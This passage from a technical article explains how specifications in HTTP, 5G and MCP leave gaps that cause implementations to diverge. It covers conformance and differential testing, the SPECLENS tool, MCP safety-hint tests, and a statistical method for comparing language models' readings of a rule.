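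These arguments apply mainly to text that a language model interprets. Ordinary code can't use judgment when a label is missing. It does whatever its programmer decided, and another host's programmer may have decided differently. It therefore seems sensible for a specification to be exact about labels, defaults and when a host must ask, but to leave the model some latitude over which files to suggest deleting. The user can then correct a poor suggestion before any file is deleted.

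Drafters can also mark the choices they have left open on purpose, since readers can't otherwise tell them from oversights. If a specification includes the sentence "The host may choose how to display the request", programmers know they are free to decide.

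## How can a specification be tested for divergent readings?

Drafters often can't see what their text leaves open, because they know what they meant. Testing can reveal these gaps, but each kind of test finds different faults. A conformance test checks one program against the behavior the specification requires. A differential test gives several programs the same input and compares the results.

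All eight systems that Gont and Yourtchenko surveyed implemented TCP's urgent pointer using the definition that the standard had ruled out. A conformance test would have failed all eight, but a differential test would have found nothing because they all used the same definition. A differential test does find that two base station programs behave differently when a 5G network sends a command to release a data session that no longer exists. The standard has no rule for this case, so nobody can write a conformance test for it.

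| Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| a program fails a conformance test | the program is wrong, or the tester misread the specification |
| a program passes a conformance test | it behaves correctly in the cases tested |
| two programs differ | the specification permits both behaviors, or at least one program is wrong |
| two programs agree | the specification is clear, or both developers made the same guess or mistake |

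After a differential test, someone still has to read the specification to see whether it caused the disagreements. The RPKI researchers did this for the 61 disagreements they found and traced 23 to the RFCs.

### How well do web servers follow HTTP?

In *Who's Breaking the Rules?*, Rautenstrauch and Stock (2024) selected 106 rules from 12 documents that define HTTP and related security features. They left out everything marked MAY and every rule whose violation wouldn't show in a server's response. One such rule requires a server to ignore a certain header if it has no modification date for the page. An outsider can't tell whether the server has that date or whether it ignored the header.

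The researchers tested nine popular server programs, mostly with default settings, and 9,990 live websites. They sent malformed requests only to their own copies of the nine programs, because such requests might have harmed a live site.

| | Server programs | Live websites |
|---|---|---|
| broke at least one rule | 9 of 9 | 9,431 of the 9,468 that could be reached |
| rules broken by each | 6 to 10 | 4.7 on average, 16 at most |
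| different rules broken | 16 | 68 |

Popular and obscure websites broke the same number of rules on average. Many violations do little harm by themselves, and the researchers classed only 55 of the 106 rules as relevant to security. Of these, 37 were broken by at least one website or program.

The most commonly broken rule concerns a header that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections. A server that supports this header should send it when a browser signals that it prefers encryption, and 8,440 sites failed to do so at least once. But the rule applies only to sites that can safely promise encryption, and the researchers couldn't always tell which sites those were. They were sure of 2,386 violations because those sites sent the header in other responses.

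Rautenstrauch and Stock point out that such tests can prove that a program violates a specification but never that it conforms. A failure also doesn't show that the specification is unclear. HTTP requires a server to return a particular error if a request names no host, an invalid host or two hosts. Each of the nine programs failed to return it in at least one of these cases. Apache accepted the invalid host but rejected the other two, while Node.js accepted all three. A differential test would also have found this disagreement, even though the rule is clear.

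Some developers may be following an old version of a specification. Apache's source code contains 66 references to RFC 2616, the 1999 HTTP standard, and only four to the current RFC 9110.

The study found two faults in the specifications themselves. One is a contradiction between rules from different documents. A server should redirect a browser to the encrypted site if the browser sends an unencrypted request and signals that it prefers encryption. The server should also answer with error 405 if a request uses a method that it blocks. A request can meet both conditions, but a response has only one status code, so the server has to break one of the rules. Many live sites that failed the redirect test had returned codes such as 405 for some requests.

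The other fault was advice against sending two separate headers for a site's content security policy, which limits what a page may load. Security experts recommend two policies, and separate headers are probably the easiest way to maintain them. The researchers reported this to the World Wide Web Consortium, which removed the advice.

### How SPECLENS finds a missing rule

The 5G standards define each message's format in a formal notation and describe in prose how a program should handle it. The notation permits far more combinations than the prose covers. SPECLENS, published in September 2026, searches for the uncovered combinations and designs a differential test for each. Dang and colleagues ran it on 36 procedures from six protocols, where a procedure is an exchange of messages that accomplishes one task, such as connecting a phone.

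SPECLENS works in six steps:

1. It collects the passages and message tables that concern one procedure, and follows their cross-references within the document.
2. A language model searches for missing or loose rules. One pass examines single messages, asking whether a rule applies and what its result is. Another examines sequences, such as two events that happen at once or a retry that might never end. For each finding, the model must cite the text and describe how a program could get into that situation.
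3. The model classifies the finding as a gap or a fork.
4. The model writes down two to four behaviors that the text would allow. An ordinary program compares them and drops the finding if nobody could observe a difference.
5. The same program plans a test: how to reach the situation, which message to send, and what each behavior would look like. The model fills in real message names and values but may not change the expected results.
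6. The search starts again without the earlier findings, because a model that sees examples tends to produce more of the same. It stops when two runs in a row consist of at least 80% repeats, which took three to five runs per procedure.

In the session-release case, the network's command lists a session that is no longer active, as routinely happens in real networks. A base station might skip the stale entry or reject the command. This is the most serious kind of difference in expected results, because one program acts on a message that another rejects.

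Dang and colleagues gave this command to OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, two independent open-source programs. OpenAirInterface skipped the stale entry, while srsRAN rejected the command and disconnected the phone.

In all, the tests confirmed 60 divergences:

| What differed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the action | 32 | the session-release case |
| the state afterward | 16 | both report that they have canceled a subscription, but one keeps it active |
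| only the notification | 12 | both ignore a command about an unknown phone, but one also reports an error |

A test that compared only the first replies would have missed the subscription fault. To detect such faults, SPECLENS sends a later message that the two states would handle differently.

Most tests isolated the relevant code from the rest of the program so that timing and network problems couldn't affect the result. The team also reproduced six of the divergences on a running network.

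### How reliable are its findings?

Dang and colleagues used three inexpensive language models and checked the 197 findings from one of them, GPT-5.4 mini. For 40 findings, the source code showed that the two 5G programs handled the case differently. Two experts compared the other 157 with the standards; both accepted 145, and both rejected two. In total, 185 of the 197 findings were supported, or 94%. The 60 confirmed divergences came from all three models' findings, so they aren't a subset of the 197.

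Nobody has a complete list of the faults, so the study can't estimate SPECLENS's recall, the proportion of them it found. The small overlap between the three models' findings suggests that many faults remain. Only 5% to 17% of the findings came from all three models, depending on how strictly the team matched them, and 28% to 54% came from at least two. If each model had found nearly everything, their lists would have been nearly identical. A finding cost between $0.08 and $0.38, so a standards body could afford to run several models on every draft. Dang and colleagues recommend combining the models' findings for a thorough review and keeping only the shared ones for a quick check.

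SPECLENS also examines each procedure separately, within one document, so it can't find a case that falls between two documents that are each complete on their own. The tests can also miss a gap if two programs fill it in the same way by chance.

The team also tested whether stronger models need these steps. It gave whole specifications to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which could write scripts and choose how to search. The models reported 530 faults, of which 244 (46%) were genuine. The false reports included choices the standard deliberately left open, 38 cases that involved malformed messages, and 30 where the standard left the matter to another document.

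In four procedures where SPECLENS had 36 findings, the two stronger models together fully recovered only 14 of them. But the study doesn't report how many of the 244 genuine faults the models found had been missed by SPECLENS. The evidence that SPECLENS is more precise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more complete, although the 94% and 46% figures came from different checks.

A fairer comparison uses the same three inexpensive models for both methods. SPECLENS produced 525 findings, and a simple request to list every fault produced 551. The SPECLENS findings covered more sections of the standards (336 against 287) and included fewer repeats of the same kind of missing rule (155 against 269). A larger share involved several steps of a procedure (58% against 42%), and these cases are probably the hardest for a human reader to notice.

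### Would a formal specification prevent the problem?

Earlier tools looked for unclear sentences. In 2021, Jane Yen and colleagues presented SAGE, which parsed an RFC and tried to turn it into code. They applied it to the standard for ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, and found five ambiguous passages and six under-specified ones. After people rewrote these passages, SAGE generated a program that worked with Linux. SPECLENS and RFCScope use language models instead of SAGE's grammar rules. Dang and colleagues describe SAGE as a tool for sentences that have more than one grammatical reading. Session release is a different problem, because a standard can fail to cover the stale entry even when every sentence is clear.

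If a protocol has a formal specification written as a state machine, software can list every combination of state and message that lacks a rule. It can also check whether the design has the security properties it claims. *The Fault in Our Drafts* mentions a formal analysis that found the design of a US standard for random number generators lacked a security property, and another that found two vulnerabilities in the specification of a web payment interface.

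The RPKI researchers nevertheless decided against formal verification for their own study, for several reasons:

- Somebody has to translate the prose into a formal model and may make mistakes. The model may also be unable to express that a sentence is vague.
- In a system with many parts, the number of possible states grows too quickly for the software to check. Previous studies therefore covered only one mechanism at a time, while RPKI has about 50 interdependent RFCs.
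- A model leaves out much of what happens in practice, such as a firewall or a server that stops responding.

Their main example is DNSSEC. A formal analysis proved the standard correct and secure, but later research found that attackers could downgrade its protection. Such a proof covers only the model and the properties being checked.

Dang and colleagues add that modeling a single 5G procedure by hand can take a whole research paper, and the standards body revises its documents every quarter. SPECLENS avoids most of this work by building only the small part of a state machine needed for each finding.

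These objections mostly concern large systems already specified in prose, and are weaker for a small set of new rules. MCP's `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` have only nine combinations, so the maintainers could publish a table defining each one, and a short program could check that none was missing. The table could also list what a host must do in each case, if the maintainers were willing to set requirements for hosts.

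### Do MCP's official tests cover the safety hints?

*MCP Conformance Test Framework* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) is the official set of conformance tests for MCP. It tests a server by connecting to it as a client, and tests a client by starting a server for it and recording the messages between them. The results affect the official ranking of SDKs. An SDK must pass every applicable test for the top tier and 80% of them for the second.

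The maintainers also require a test for any change to the specification that affects observable behavior before the change can become final. Model Context Protocol lists this rule as proposed in March 2026 and since made final. The change's sponsor must make sure that a file lists every MUST and SHOULD in the change, each with either a test or a reason for not testing it. A MAY needs no entry.

Model Context Protocol's rationale for the rule is that programmers translate English into code, and late tests sometimes show that two "compliant" SDKs disagree. Writing a test early may reveal unclear wording while it is still easy to fix. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes precedence, but anyone can dispute a test, and the dispute may lead to clearer text.

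The official tests apparently don't cover the safety hints. *Conformance Testing*, by Rust SDK contributor alexhancock, lists the results of 30 server tests and 24 client tests. No test's name refers to the hints, and 20 of the client tests concern authorization. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage* reproduces the official list of tested requirements for 12 changes to MCP, none of which concerns tool annotations.

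This evidence isn't conclusive. A general test, such as the one that requests a server's list of tools, might incidentally check the format of a hint. The collection of tests has also grown. XukuLLC's *Conformance evidence* (2026) records an August run with 50 tests for the July version of MCP but doesn't name them.

But the omission is unsurprising, because the hints date from March 2025 and the rule about tests doesn't apply to earlier changes. The rule also exempts requirements about what a client displays or does internally. Of the 159 requirements in the 12 changes on mcpkit's list, the official tests cover 79, leave out 78 for stated reasons, and have yet to cover two.

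Some of the omitted requirements resemble the rules for safety hints. One specifies the default for clients to assume when a server doesn't state how long a result stays fresh. The list omits it because a test server can't observe how a client manages its stored results. Another forbids clients from assuming they will receive a certain kind of login token, and the list omits it partly because an assumption is a "mental-state". The rule that clients MUST treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted would be equally hard to test.

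A test can cover a missing value if its absence affects the messages a client sends. The official tests include one for the rule that a missing `resultType` means "complete".

The effect of a safety hint can also be visible from outside the host. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), all the hints except `openWorldHint` mostly help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before it calls a tool. A host waiting for confirmation hasn't sent the call yet, so a tester could run a server that offers a harmless stand-in for `delete_file` with each of the nine combinations of hints, approve nothing, and record which calls arrive.

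As a differential test, this would let users compare hosts, including closed-source products, whose code Yao and colleagues couldn't read. It couldn't be a strict conformance test, because MCP's call for a human in the loop is only a SHOULD, and the official tests report a violated SHOULD as a warning.

Browser developers already test a related set of labels in WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an AI agent. WPT's *WebMCP*, part of the browsers' shared test collection, registers a tool with `readOnlyHint: true` and examines the annotations that the browser returns. *WebMCP registerTool succeeds with empty annotations* covers a tool without the hint. A similar test with the hint set to false would have exposed the fault in mcp-go, which dropped false values. The WPT tests check whether the browser preserves a label, but not what an agent does with it.

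### Testing a language model against its specification

AI developers also have conformance tests. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals and the independent SpecEval take a model specification as given and grade models' answers against it. The notes that guide OpenAI's grader may settle an ambiguity in the specification that its drafters would want to know about. To find such ambiguities, OpenAI could run the grader with and without the notes and look for prompts where the verdict changes.

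The comparison of 12 models by Zhang and colleagues was closer to a differential test. Drafters could make such a comparison more informative by first writing down the possible readings, as SPECLENS does. Suppose a rule tells an agent to ask before deleting "the user's files". The phrase could mean files that the user created or all files in the user's folders. A good test would involve a report that the agent wrote and saved in the user's folder, because the agent should ask before deleting it only under the second reading. A family photo wouldn't distinguish the readings, since the agent should ask under either one.

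A language model may also behave differently each time it receives the same request, so one run of each model isn't enough. Agreement between models has to be measured as a rate. Let p be the share of runs in which model A asks before deleting the report, and q the share for model B. If the runs are independent, the probability that one run of A and one run of B differ is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If two models each ask in 90% of runs, they will differ 18% of the time, even though they behave the same way overall. Two runs of the same model will also differ 18% of the time. To measure how much the models diverge, a tester can take the rate at which they disagree with each other and subtract the average rate at which each disagrees with itself. This gives (p − q)², where p and q are the rates at which the two models ask.

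| A asks | B asks | A and B differ | Average disagreement with itself | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 90% | 40% | 58% | 33% | 25% |

Without this correction, a drafter might rewrite a sentence that both models already interpret in the same way.

The remaining divergence could come from the models' training. To test the wording, a drafter has to change only the rule and keep the model, the requests and the surrounding software the same, much as He and colleagues did with their revised rules. If the new wording brings a model closer to always asking or never asking, the old wording probably left more room for interpretation. The drafter also has to check that this more consistent behavior is the intended one.

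Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If an agent asks before deleting the report in all 20 runs, it might still delete without asking up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. A host that decides in ordinary code whether to ask needs far fewer runs, because it should give the same answer each time it receives the same labels and settings.
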